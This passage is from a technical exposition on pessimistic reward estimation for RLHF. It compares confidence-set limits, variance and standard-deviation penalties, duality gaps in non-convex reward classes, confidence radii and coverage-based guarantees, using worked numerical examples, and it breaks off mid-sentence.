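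Some infinite standard errors result from a poor choice of baseline. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them provide information about only the second weight. The uncertainty in the first response's value is therefore unbounded, but the uncertainty in its value relative to the second response is not. Their rule of thumb is to subtract the most common feature vector in the data.

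To handle directions that remain uncovered, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple κ of the identity matrix to the data covariance, which makes it invertible. (They call this multiple λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) At the value of κ they suggest, the radius of their confidence set is proportional to W√κ, where W is the largest length that the class allows for θ. The standard error along an uncovered direction of unit length is 1/√κ. The deduction is the product of the two, a constant times W, so it does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. The added term replaces the class's hard limit on the length of θ with a soft limit of about the same size.

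### Methods that penalize the standard deviation

The main algorithm of Zhu and colleagues is the hard limit in its linear form. Its confidence set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, and its score for a policy is the fitted value minus the ellipsoid's radius times a standard error for the whole policy. They measure distance with the plain covariance of the feature differences, without the factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) that appears in H. That factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.007 for a pair whose fitted scores differ by 5. The plain covariance therefore gives full weight to a comparison with a near-certain outcome, although its result provides little information about the exact size of the score difference. A constant in the radius compensates by allowing for the least informative case.

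They also prove that some correction of this kind is necessary. They construct a problem with four responses and linear rewards in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. The pessimistic rule's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

For neural reward models, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the same idea to the last layer only. Their method, AdvPO, freezes the rest of the network and searches an ellipsoid of last-layer weights for the worst case. The baseline is a set of reference responses, such as the ones that people preferred in the dataset. In the notation used here, with a matrix M in place of H, AdvPO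 lowers the reward of a response with features φ by

φᵀM⁻¹c / λ*, where λ* = √(cᵀM⁻¹c / 2ζ).

A response loses reward if its features point in the direction the policy has already moved from the reference responses, and gains reward if they point the opposite way. The average deduction under the policy, relative to the reference responses, is cᵀM⁻¹c/λ*. This equals √(2ζ) times the standard error, because λ* is proportional to the standard error and AdvPO recomputes it as the policy moves. Freezing λ* at its value for one policy would make the same code penalize variance.

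AdvPO builds the matrix M from the features of single responses, plus a small multiple of the identity, but the likelihood depends only on differences within pairs. In the two-response example above, N comparisons make M approximately N times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). For a policy that differs from the baseline by one unit of the first feature, the standard error computed from M is then 1/√N, but the true standard error is infinite because no comparison gives information about the first weight. AdvPO can therefore assign low uncertainty to the weight of a feature that the two responses in every pair share, such as the topic of the prompt.

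### One reward for the policy, or one for each response

The uncertainty can be computed once for the whole policy or separately for each response. The hard limit and the penalty both use a single pessimistic reward function, and a function that is too low on one prompt may have to be too high on another. Penalizing each response separately lets the reward function change from one response to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is at least as pessimistic, because the average of the responses' standard errors is at least as large as the standard error of their average reward.

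Penalizing each response separately can subtract much more than penalizing the policy as a whole. Suppose there are 100 prompts with one response each, and each response has a standard error of 0.8, with uncorrelated errors. The standard error of the average value is then 0.08, so at ζ = 2 the hard limit subtracts 0.16 for the policy as a whole, but 1.6 if it treats each response separately. A variance penalty at λ = 0.4 subtracts 0.008 and 0.8, respectively. The two deductions differ by a factor of 10 for the standard deviation and 100 for the variance. This gap disappears if the policy exploits the same misjudged feature, such as length, on every prompt, because the errors then do not cancel.

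Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with a version that penalizes each response using the same uncertainty estimate. On 100 prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, judges preferred AdvPO's summaries 67 times and the other version's 30 times. On 200 prompts from a dialogue dataset, the margin was smaller, 36% to 24.5%. AdvPO both calculates its penalty over the whole policy and subtracts reference responses, so either could contribute to the advantage. The full method beat AdvPO without reference responses 74 to 17 on the summaries, so the reference responses may explain most of the advantage on that dataset. The paper does not compare AdvPO without reference responses against the per-response version, which would show how much the whole-policy calculation contributes.

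*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* penalizes each response by its Mahalanobis distance from ordinary responses, which measures distance in feature space relative to how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. The distance is not squared, so this is a penalty on standard deviation. An appendix presents the penalty as theoretically equivalent to taking the worst reward in an ellipsoid, but the proof has a gap. It starts from a single worst reward for the whole policy, then moves the minimization inside the average over responses as if this left the value unchanged. In general this step gives only a lower bound, for the reason Zhang and colleagues give, so the proof supports the more pessimistic per-response rule instead.

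The same proof replaces the covariance of feature differences with the covariance of single responses, assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent. Two responses to the same prompt normally share features, so this substitution has the same weakness as AdvPO's M. Finally, a free coefficient replaces the ellipsoid's radius, so the confidence set determines the penalty's form but not its size. In the experiments, a coefficient of 0.1 works best.

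Another way to estimate s is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and measure the spread of their scores for a response. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a fixed multiple of this spread. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as penalizing variance, but its formula takes the square root of the variance. The spread is a useful estimate only if the models disagree where the data are thin. The models in Zhai and colleagues' ensemble share a base network and differ only in small added matrices. Zhai and colleagues found these models too similar and added a training term to make them differ more.

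A per-response rule is more natural when the task is to choose a single response. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) generate several candidate answers and select the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence limit. This limit is the estimated reward minus a multiple of its standard error, and the confidence level sets the multiple, as the radius would. Their theory assumes that the compared pairs vary in every direction of the feature space, so the problem of uncovered directions does not arise.

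### A penalty on variance from a Gaussian belief

The variance penalty also has a derivation that starts from beliefs about the reward instead of from a loss. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the reward of each response by a probability distribution p. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from p to Q. The lowest total of expected reward and cost is

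−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over p. If p is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², this equals m − s²/(2β), which is the penalized value with β in place of λ.

The agreement follows from the quadratic approximation. Suppose the belief about the weights θ is Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Shifting its mean by δ then gives a KL divergence of ½δᵀHδ, which equals the quadratic excess loss. For a given response, the adversary's best shift lowers the mean reward by s²/β and has a divergence of s²/(2β²), which is the formula for the effective radius.

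Hahami and colleagues then set the adversary's coefficient equal to the KL coefficient that restrains the policy. They present this as a principled default that removes a free setting, though they also say the two coefficients have distinct roles and that they equate them for simplicity. The resulting penalty can be very large. If β is 0.05, the KL coefficient that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments with human preferences, a response with s = 0.8 loses 6.4 units of reward, and the effective radius is 128, as it was for policy B.

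The optimal policy scales each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is now the adjusted reward, so the variance term contributes a factor of exp(−s²/(2β²)), whose exponent is minus the effective radius. For a response with B's fitted value and standard error, the total exponent is 40 − 128 = −88, and for one with A's it is 20 − 2 = 18. Halving β doubles the first term of each exponent and quadruples the second. An engineer who lowers the KL coefficient to let the policy move further would therefore also penalize uncertain responses much more heavily. The mathematics is sound, but nothing in the comparisons supports this particular trade-off between reward and uncertainty.

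The variance formula can also penalize too heavily when the scores are not Gaussian. Suppose that eight of ten ensemble members score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1 the variance formula gives 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. The exact expression gives −0.84 and can never fall below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues show the same overshoot in an illustration with ten models. They also derive two simpler ensemble rules as limits of the exact expression, which approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks to zero.

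| Source | Penalizes | Computed for | What sets the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | s | whole policy | theoretical radius |
| Zhang and colleagues | s | whole policy | tuned radius |
| *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | s | each response | tuned coefficient |
| Zhai and colleagues | s | each response | fixed coefficient |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | s | each response | confidence level |
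| Hahami and colleagues | s² | each response | KL coefficient |
| Penalized problem, G + λe | s² | whole policy | λ |

Errors in the estimate of s also matter more under a variance penalty. Doubling s doubles the deduction under the hard limit but quadruples it under the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five ensemble members at about 71%, which corresponds to roughly 35% for the standard deviation.

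The two penalties also have different units. Both m and s are in units of reward, so multiplying every score by ten multiplies m − 2s by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The variance term grows a hundredfold, so λ has to grow tenfold to keep the same ranking. A value of λ copied from another project is therefore meaningless unless the two reward models score responses on the same scale.

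## Reward classes that are not convex

When the reward class is not convex, as is usual for a neural network of fixed size, some radii may have no matching penalty coefficient, even though the Bradley-Terry loss is still convex in the scores. The best lower bound over all coefficients can also be below the worst case over the confidence set, and the difference is the duality gap.

### A network with one hidden unit

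Suppose people judge responses by length, and let x be a response's length minus the right length. A network with a single hidden unit gives each response the score −max(0, wx), where the weight w lies between −5 and 5. This penalizes responses that are too long if w is positive and too short if w is negative. The average of the functions for w = 2 and w = −2 is −|x|, which penalizes both. No single w produces that function, so the class is not convex.

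A reward class can be convex even when the loss is not convex in the network's weights. For example, if the reward is uvx, where u and v are weights, the loss is not convex in u and v, which can make training harder. But the functions this reward can represent are the multiples of x, which form a convex class, so the earlier result still holds.

Suppose response a has the right length (x = 0), b is too long (x = 1) and c is too short (x = −1). As in the earlier example, people compare a and b 100 times and a wins 70. Nobody compares c. The policy always answers c and the baseline always answers b. With a positive w, a and c score 0 and b scores −w, so a's lead over b and the policy's relative value are both w. With a negative w, a and b score the same, so the excess loss is 8.23. The relative value is again w, which can now be as low as −5.

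A radius of 2 rules out every negative w, so the worst case is still 0.422. In the convex version, a coefficient of 0.104 matched this radius. Here it selects w = −5, because G + λe there is −5 + 0.104 × 8.23 = −4.14, below the 0.63 at w = 0.422. The search avoids w = −5 only if λ exceeds about 0.707, and then the selected reward's excess loss is below 0.05. So no coefficient gives an effective radius between 0.05 and 8.2.

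### Three rewards and a missing coefficient

A class with only three members, such as three separately trained reward models, makes the geometry easier to see. For some fixed policy, let them have these values:

| Reward | Excess loss e | Relative value G | G + λe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 1.5λ |
| Far | 3 | 0 | 3λ |

At radius 2, the hard limit allows Near and Middle, so the worst case is 0.8, under Middle. The penalty selects Middle only if Middle has the lowest total of the three. Middle's total is below Near's only if λ < 0.133 and below Far's only if λ > 0.533, so no coefficient selects Middle. As λ falls, the selected reward changes directly from Near to Far at λ = 1/3, where both have a total of 1 and Middle has 1.3.

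Bisecting on λ to find an effective radius of 2 therefore converges to λ = 1/3 but never reaches that radius. The effective radius is 0 when λ is just above 1/3, so there is no pessimism, and it jumps to 3 when λ is just below. At 3, the selected reward makes the observed choices 20 times less probable than the best fit does, whereas a radius of 2 allows a factor of only 7.4.

On the earlier plot of relative value against excess loss, the lower convex envelope of the three points is the highest convex curve that lies on or below all of them. Here it is the straight segment from Near at (0, 1.0) to Far at (3, 0). Middle lies above the segment, at 0.8 where the segment is at 0.5. A line of slope −λ moving up from below therefore always touches Near or Far before Middle.

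The envelope also gives the size of the duality gap. At ζ = 2, the weak-duality bound (the penalized minimum minus λζ) is 3λ − 2λ = λ for coefficients up to 1/3 and 1 − 2λ for larger ones. The best bound is therefore 1/3, at λ = 1/3, which equals the envelope's height at an excess loss of 2. The worst case under the hard limit is 0.8, so the gap is about 0.47. The gap is zero at radius 0 and at any radius of 3 or more, but it is almost 0.8 just below 3, where the limit still excludes Far and the envelope has dropped nearly to Far's value.

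The two methods can select the same reward even when there is a gap. If Middle had a relative value of 0.3, it would lie below the line from Near to Far, and any λ between 0.2 and 0.467 would select it, as would the hard limit at radius 2. The best bound would still be 0.2, leaving a gap of 0.1, because no reward in the class lies exactly at the radius. When the gap is zero, the hard-limited reward is always among those that the best coefficient selects.

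### A smooth curve with the same problem

This failure can also occur when the attainable points form an unbroken curve rather than isolated points. Ramirez and colleagues give an example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which the task is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x runs from 0 to π/2 and ε lies between 0 and 1. Here cos x corresponds to the relative value, sin x to the excess loss and ε to the radius. As x grows, the point (sin x, cos x) moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) along a quarter circle that bulges upwards.

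Since cos x falls as x grows, the constrained solution is the largest permitted x, which is x* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 this is 0.524, where cos x is 0.866. The slope of the curve there gives a multiplier of ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.577. However, the penalized objective cos x + c sin x has second derivative −cos x − c sin x, which is negative inside the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The objective is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the endpoints tie when c = 1. Any c below 1 selects π/2, which violates the limit, and any c above 1 selects 0, which meets the limit but gives the highest possible value of cos x.

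With c = 0.577, the constrained solution x* maximizes the penalized objective, which is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2. Gradient descent moves to 0 from any point left of x* and to π/2 from any point right of it, so the outcome depends on the starting point as well as the coefficient. The best lower bound is 1 − ε = 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.366. Training can reach x* if the coefficient is adjusted along the way and its updates are damped enough.

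Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that a fixed coefficient reaches only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope. They add that checking whether a given point lies on the envelope is difficult in practice, because it requires knowing the curve around that point, which means solving the constrained problem first.

Two of their experiments suggest that the problem does not always arise in practice. In one, they trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and penalized the share of active weights, with a target of 50%. The share fell gradually as the coefficient rose, from 54.2% at 0.178 to 50.5% at 0.221 and 46.9% at 0.274, so a fixed coefficient came close to the target even without convexity. In the other, a linear classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The average was 54% at a coefficient of 1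 and 75% at the next value tried, 2.15, and none of the 20 values gave 70%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might find a suitable coefficient, so the jump may only reflect the spacing of the values. Neither experiment involves a reward model.

### Mixtures and averages of rewards

One way to close the gap is to let the adversary choose a reward at random and apply the limit to the average excess loss. This works because mixtures of rewards reach every point on the envelope. In the three-reward example, choosing Far with probability 2/3 and Near with probability 1/3 gives an average excess loss of 2 and an average relative value of 1/3, which equals the best bound.

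But it disappears because the hard worst case has fallen from 0.8 to 1/3. The penalty is no less pessimistic than before, and the mixture includes Far, which the original limit ruled out. The penalty also doesn't favor this mixture over others, because Near and Far tie at λ = 1/3 and so does every mixture of the two.

Another way is to enlarge the class to its convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of its members. This can lower the worst case further, because the loss of an averaged reward is at most the average of the losses. For the network with one hidden unit, the hull contains the functions −u·max(0, x) − v·max(0, −x), where u and v are nonnegative and sum to at most 5. These functions can penalize long and short responses at the same time. At radius 2, the worst of them has u = 0.422 and v = 4.578, which gives the policy a relative value of −4.16.

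| Adversary at radius 2 | Worst-case relative value |
|---|---|
| One network with one hidden unit | 0.42 |
| Random choice among such networks | −0.60 |
| Weighted average of such networks | −4.16 |

The middle row is also the best bound that a penalty gives for the original class, so the duality gap there is 1.02. None of the comparisons included c, so they contain no evidence about its score. The 0.42 depends entirely on the network's built-in assumption that length is penalized in only one direction, so we can't treat it as the correct answer and the lower figures as excessive.

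If the reward class is not convex, the value can also depend on whether the policy or the reward is chosen first. Suppose two rewards fit the data equally well. One scores response a at 1 and response b at −1, the other does the reverse, and both score the baseline's response at 0. If the policy is chosen first, playing a and b half the time each guarantees a value of 0 relative to the baseline. If the reward is chosen first, the policy can play whichever response that reward scores at 1, for a relative value of 1. The average of the two rewards scores both responses at 0, so adding it to the class lowers the second value to 0. This is why Liu and colleagues need a convex class when they swap the order.

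### Classes that are close to convex

If every function in the hull is close to some function in the class, the gap should be small. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, prove a bound of this kind for problems that minimize one average loss while limiting others. They assume that the losses are bounded and change by at most M for each unit of change in the model's output. They also assume that every function in the hull is within an average distance ν of some function in the class, and that some function in the class satisfies the limits with room to spare. If the losses are convex, the gap is then at most

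(1 + μ)Mν,

where μ is the multiplier for the hull when the limit is tighter by Mν.

To apply this to a reward model, take the output to be the difference in score between two responses. The Bradley-Terry loss and the relative value then both have M = 1. Chamon and colleagues limit the average loss, so their μ equals λN. The bound becomes

gap ≤ (1 + λN)ν,

where λ is the multiplier for the hull at the smaller radius ζ − Nν.

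The proof compares the class's hard worst case and its penalty bound with the hull's worst case at this smaller radius. Replacing the hull's worst-case reward with the closest member of the class adds at most Nν to the excess loss, which keeps it within ζ, and changes the relative value by at most ν. So the class's hard worst case is at most ν above the hull's value at the smaller radius. Because the hull is convex, some multiplier λ makes its penalty bound equal its worst case at that radius. Using the same λ for the class at radius ζ gives a lower bound at most λNν below the hull's value. Adding the two differences gives the result.

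A finite preference dataset satisfies most of these conditions. Bounded scores keep the losses bounded, and the best-fitting reward strictly satisfies the limit as long as Nν is less than ζ. The dataset violates Chamon and colleagues' condition that the data distribution is non-atomic, meaning that no single data point has positive probability, because each of its N comparisons has probability 1/N. But they need this condition only when the losses are not convex, and the losses here are convex.

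That last requirement is very demanding for a reward network. With 10,000 comparisons and a radius of 2, ν has to be below 0.0002, so the network has to match every average of reward networks to within 0.0002 units of reward. If ν is much smaller, at 0.00001, and λ is 0.1, the gap is at most about 0.01. However, λ is the multiplier for the hull, and finding it requires solving the enlarged problem. If scores range from 0 to 5, all that is known in advance is that λ is at most 10/1.9 ≈ 5.3, which gives a bound of 0.53 on the gap.

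Chamon and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. This implies that ν shrinks as networks grow, but it doesn't give the value of ν for any particular network. For the network with one hidden unit, some functions in the hull are 1.67 away from every member of the class. Over 100 comparisons this adds up to 167, which exceeds the radius of 2, so the theorem gives no bound. A larger network reduces ν, but a richer class also needs a larger radius to contain the true reward with the same probability. If training changes only the last layer, the reward is linear in fixed features, so with a convex limit on the weights, ν is zero and there is no gap.

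Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, prove that there is no gap under different conditions, which do not require the loss or the class to be convex. The data distribution must be non-atomic, Slater's condition must hold, and the class must be decomposable. A class is decomposable if, for any two functions in it and any region of inputs, it also contains the function that equals one inside the region and the other outside it. In the three-reward example, a decomposable class could use Far on some prompts and Near on the rest, in proportions that give an excess loss of 2 and a relative value of 1/3.

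A finite dataset is atomic, but with thousands of prompts one could come close to any split. The larger obstacle is that a network of fixed size cannot switch between two reward functions at an arbitrary boundary. If it could, the worst case under the hard constraint would fall, which would again close the gap.

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for problems in which every data point must satisfy the limit separately. The gap is at most Mν times the average multiplier, plus Mν₀, where ν is the largest approximation error on the constrained data and ν₀ is the average error in the objective. The paper assumes a strongly convex objective, but the relative value G is only linear. This is a minor problem because the proof uses strong convexity only to rule out a gap in the hull, and ordinary convexity with Slater's condition is enough for that.

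The separate limits are a bigger problem because people disagree. In the example with 70 wins out of 100, the best-fitting reward has a loss of 1.20 on each of the 30 comparisons that b won. A limit on every comparison must be at least 1.20 to admit that reward, and a limit of 1.20 admits every lead from −0.85 to 0.85. It would admit the same leads if a had won 99 times. Because the admitted leads do not depend on how often each response won, the separate limits cannot replace a limit on the total loss.

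Even a small gap would not ensure that the penalty selects the right reward. The theorem of Chamon and colleagues guarantees only that at least one of the rewards selected by the best coefficient satisfies the limit, and Boero and colleagues stress that their own result may not hold for every minimizer. In the three-reward example, the best coefficient selects both Near, which satisfies the limit, and Far, which does not, and neither is the hard-limited reward. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) finds that the distance of individual solutions from the constrained optimum depends on the model's capacity and the curvature of the objective. G is linear and so has no curvature, and the Bradley-Terry loss has curvature only in the score differences that people compared.

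### A safe bound from the wrong reward

The penalty still gives a valid lower bound when it selects the wrong reward. Any reward within radius ζ incurs a penalty of at most λζ, so its relative value is at least the penalized minimum minus λζ. This holds for the true reward if it lies in the confidence set. A statistical guarantee for the penalized method uses the same inequality and does not require convexity. The table below shows the bound for the three-reward example at radius 2, where the hard worst case is 0.8.

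| λ | Selected reward | Its relative value | Penalized minimum | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Far | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Far | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Far | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | Near | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Near | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Every bound is below 0.8, so the method is safe, but it is much more pessimistic than the hard limit. The subtraction is essential because, at λ = 0.4, the penalized minimum and the relative value under the selected reward are both 1.0, which overstates the hard worst case.

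When the selected reward r satisfies the limit, the bound is at most λ(ζ − e(r)) below the hard worst case. This is because the relative value under r is exactly that far above the bound, and the hard worst case cannot exceed the relative value under any admitted reward. At λ = 0.4, Near therefore places the hard worst case between 0.2 and 1.0. Boero and colleagues recommend a similar quantity as a practical check because it can be computed after training.

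A safe bound does not guarantee the best choice of policy. Subtracting λζ does not change which policy scores highest, because the amount is the same for every policy. Suppose an alternative policy has a relative value of 0.9 under all three rewards. It scores higher than the original policy under the hard limit, 0.9 to 0.8, but lower under the penalty with λ = 0.4, 0.9 to 1.0. If the alternative is instead worth 0.5 under all three rewards, it scores lower under the hard limit, 0.5 to 0.8, but higher under the penalty with λ = 0.1, 0.5 to 0.3. Choosing by the penalty therefore lowers the hard worst case by 0.1 in the first example and by 0.3 in the second.

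The loss from such mistakes is limited. Let π* be the best policy under the hard limit and π̂ the best under the penalty. The hard worst case of π̂ is at least its bound, which is at least the bound for π*. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the hard worst case of π* and its bound. In the second example this gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the actual loss is 0.3. A large gap for π* can result in a different policy being chosen under the penalty, but a large gap for another policy may do no harm.

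All of this assumes that the inner search finds the lowest penalized total in the whole class, but gradient descent may find only a local minimum. In the network with one hidden unit, a search with λ = 0.104 that starts at the best fit stops at w = 0.422, because the total rises from 0.63 to 0.86 before it falls towards −4.14 at w = −5. At radius 2, the search misses the true minimum but matches the hard-limited reward by luck. At radius 10, the confidence set includes w = −5 and the hard worst case is −5, but the local search would give a "bound" of 0.63 − 1.04 = −0.41. A local search under the hard limit would not get stuck here, because the relative value falls all the way from the best fit to w = −5 and the excess loss never exceeds 8.23.

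## What each version guarantees, and the price of not knowing coverage

Published theorems bound how far the trained policy can fall short of another policy under the true reward, for both the hard limit and the penalty. The bound grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient C for the hard limit and with C² for the penalty. The penalty's bound is worse because its best coefficient depends on C, which nobody knows before training, whereas the hard limit's radius can be set without knowing C.

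### How large the radius has to be

The guarantee for the hard limit requires the true reward r₀ to lie in the confidence set. The best-fitting reward r̂ always fits the data at least as well as r₀, because it also fits some of the noise. The radius ζ must be at least as large as this difference in fit, e(r₀), with probability 1 − δ.

If an alternative reward is fixed before anyone collects the data, the likelihood under it divided by the likelihood under r₀ averages 1 over the datasets that r₀ could generate. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, which means the alternative's log-likelihood exceeds that of r₀ by more than ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ. For M alternatives the failure probabilities add up, so a radius of ln(M/δ) is enough to keep their total at most δ.

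A class with infinitely many rewards needs a finite substitute for M. Zhan and colleagues use brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions that encloses the choice probabilities of a group of similar rewards, one from below and one from above, with a total width of at most 1/N. If M brackets enclose the whole class, their rule is

ζ = c ln(M/δ),

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. Their proof in fact supplies a usable value, because its steps show that ln(M/δ) + 1 is enough. The extra 1 arises because the upper function's probabilities can sum to 1 + 1/N, and (1 + 1/N) to the power N is less than e.

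Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, give a radius with every constant stated. Their result covers the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards. Let d be the number of weights, W the largest length allowed for the weight vector θ, and B the most that the total loss can change per unit of change in θ. Then

ζ = ln(1/δ) + d ln(2eWB/d),

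provided that 2WB is at least d. The proof averages the likelihood ratio over all allowed weight vectors instead of counting brackets. This average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Now shrink the set of allowed vectors towards the best fit by a factor c. The shrunken copy fills a fraction cᵈ of the original volume, and every vector in it has a loss within 2WBc of the best. The average is therefore at least cᵈ exp(e(r₀) − 2WBc), so e(r₀) is at most ln(1/δ) + d ln(1/c) + 2WBc. Setting c = d/(2WB) gives the formula.

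The simpler classical rule sets ζ to half the relevant percentile of a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, because 2e(r₀) approximately follows that distribution when the sample is large, by Wilks's theorem.

### Ten parameters and ten thousand comparisons

Suppose d = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Suppose also that the feature difference between two responses has length at most 1 and θ has length at most 5, so their scores differ by at most 5.

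The 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom is 18.31, which gives ζ = 9.15. For the explicit formula, Lee and colleagues bound B by (1 + W/2)N, which is 35,000 here. The logarithm of 2e × 5 × 35,000/10 is 11.46, so ζ = 3.0 + 114.6 = 117.6. For the bracketing rule, a standard covering argument uses at most (1 + 2WN)ᵈ brackets, which gives ln M = 115.1 and ζ = 119.1.

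| Rule | Radius ζ | Standard errors subtracted, √(2ζ) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 9.15 | 4.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | 117.6 | 15.3 |
| Brackets, constants from the proof | 119.1 | 15.4 |

The last column uses the quadratic approximation for linear rewards. The chi-square value of 4.3 is larger than the 1.96 that is enough for one policy chosen in advance, because training picks the policy using the data and the confidence set has to cover all ten weights together.

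The other two radii are about thirteen times the chi-square radius, partly because their guarantees are stronger. Both hold at any sample size without a large-sample approximation. The radius of Lee and colleagues also holds at all sample sizes at once, even if earlier answers influence which pair people compare next. That extra guarantee is unnecessary for a preference dataset collected in one go. With 1,000 comparisons per weight, the chi-square value is probably close to correct if the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space.

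The norm bounds have a modest effect because they enter through a logarithm. With W = 1 instead of 5, the formula gives 93.1. In *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same radius to a mixture of ratings and pairwise comparisons, and point out that if single items have features of length 1, the difference between two can have length 2. Doubling B for this reason adds 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9. However, B is at most N in the original example, because the loss on one comparison changes by at most 1 per unit of score difference. Using this bound lowers 117.6 to 105.1.

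Lee and colleagues also convert their set into an ellipsoid, because the formulas for linear rewards require one. The rigorous conversion replaces 2ζ with 2(1 + W)ζ, which raises the deduction from 15.3 standard errors to 37.6. Most of that increase is probably slack, since the unconverted sets already look like ellipsoids in their experiments with two weights and 10,000 observations.

### Why these numbers fail for a large network

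The reward that scores all responses equally has a loss of N ln 2, or 6,931 for 10,000 comparisons, so its excess loss is at most that. If the radius is above 6,931, the confidence set contains this reward regardless of which responses people preferred. Every policy then has a worst-case relative value of 0 or less, so none can rank above the baseline.

With the norm bounds above, Lee and colleagues' formula reaches 6,931 at about 1,000 weights. For a last layer with 4,096 features, a common size in language models, it gives about 22,300. For the same layer, the chi-square rule gives about 2,120, which still excludes some rewards. However, the rule assumes a large sample, and that assumption no longer holds with fewer than three comparisons per weight.

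If training changes the whole network, even the inputs to these formulas are unclear. Many settings of the weights represent the same reward function, so the number of weights overstates how rich the class of reward functions is, and there is no agreed alternative. The bound W on the true weights is unknown. Lee and colleagues note that finding B exactly can be computationally intractable even for generalized linear models.

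All three rules also assume that the class contains the true reward and that people choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry model. Systematic disagreement among annotators violates the Bradley-Terry assumption at any network size. An engineer can still tune a radius for a large network, but has no sound basis for assigning it a confidence level.

### The guarantee for the hard limit

Let Δ(r) be the root-mean-square error of a reward r on the comparisons: the typical difference, over the pairs that data collection produces, between the lead that r gives one response over the other and the lead that r₀ gives it. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

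C = the largest value of (G(π, r₀) − G(π, r)) / Δ(r) over all rewards r in the class,

or 0 if that is negative. Suppose the policy always answers a, the baseline always answers b, and one comparison in a hundred is between a and b. A reward can be wrong by 1 about this pair and right about all others, which makes Δ equal to √0.01 = 0.1 and C equal to 10. If every comparison is between a and b, C is 1. If the policy is the baseline, C is 0.

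Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues says that, with their radius and with probability 1 − δ, the trained policy falls short of π by at most

(C/k) √(c′ ln(M/δ)/N),

where c′ is another unspecified constant and k is the smallest slope of σ over the score differences that the class allows. The theorem needs a bounded class that contains r₀, but it does not need a convex one.

The proof bounds how far the trained policy's true relative value falls short of π's. Since r₀ is in the confidence set, the trained policy's true relative value is at least its worst case. Training maximized the worst case, so the trained policy's worst case is at least π's. The shortfall is therefore at most π's true relative value minus π's worst case, which is at most C times the error Δ of the worst-case reward. Every reward in the set fits the comparisons nearly as well as r₀ does, so this Δ is of order 1/√N.

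This argument depends only on the coverage of π, so the trained policy may be poorly covered. C appears in the guarantee but not in the algorithm, so the same radius gives the right bound for both well-covered and poorly covered policies. When π is the baseline, C is 0, and the trained policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever r₀ is in the set.

Zhan and colleagues prove that the hard limit's dependence on both coverage and N is close to optimal. If the baseline is the distribution behind one side of the compared pairs, C is at most √R, where R is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability on the other side. They construct problems in which every method's expected shortfall is at least of the order of √((R − 1)/N).

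Coverage has to hold for whole responses. Suppose a response has two parts, each of which is x or y, and the data contain only xy and yx. One reward gives a point for each x and another gives a point for each y. Every response in the data scores 1 under both rewards, so comparing these responses cannot distinguish the rewards, however many comparisons there are. But xx scores 2 under the first reward, the highest possible score, and 0 under the second, the lowest. C is infinite for a policy that answers xx, even though each part on its own is well covered. Zhan and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that coverage of the separate steps is not enough.

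### The guarantee for the penalty

Zhan and colleagues offer no such theorem for their penalized version, and Liu and colleagues supply one. Let Q be the logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover the reward class, divided by δ, and let scores lie between 0 and R. Their Theorem 5.3 sets

η = (1 + exp(R))⁻² √(24Q/N)

and the KL coefficient β = 1/√N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy then falls short of π by at most

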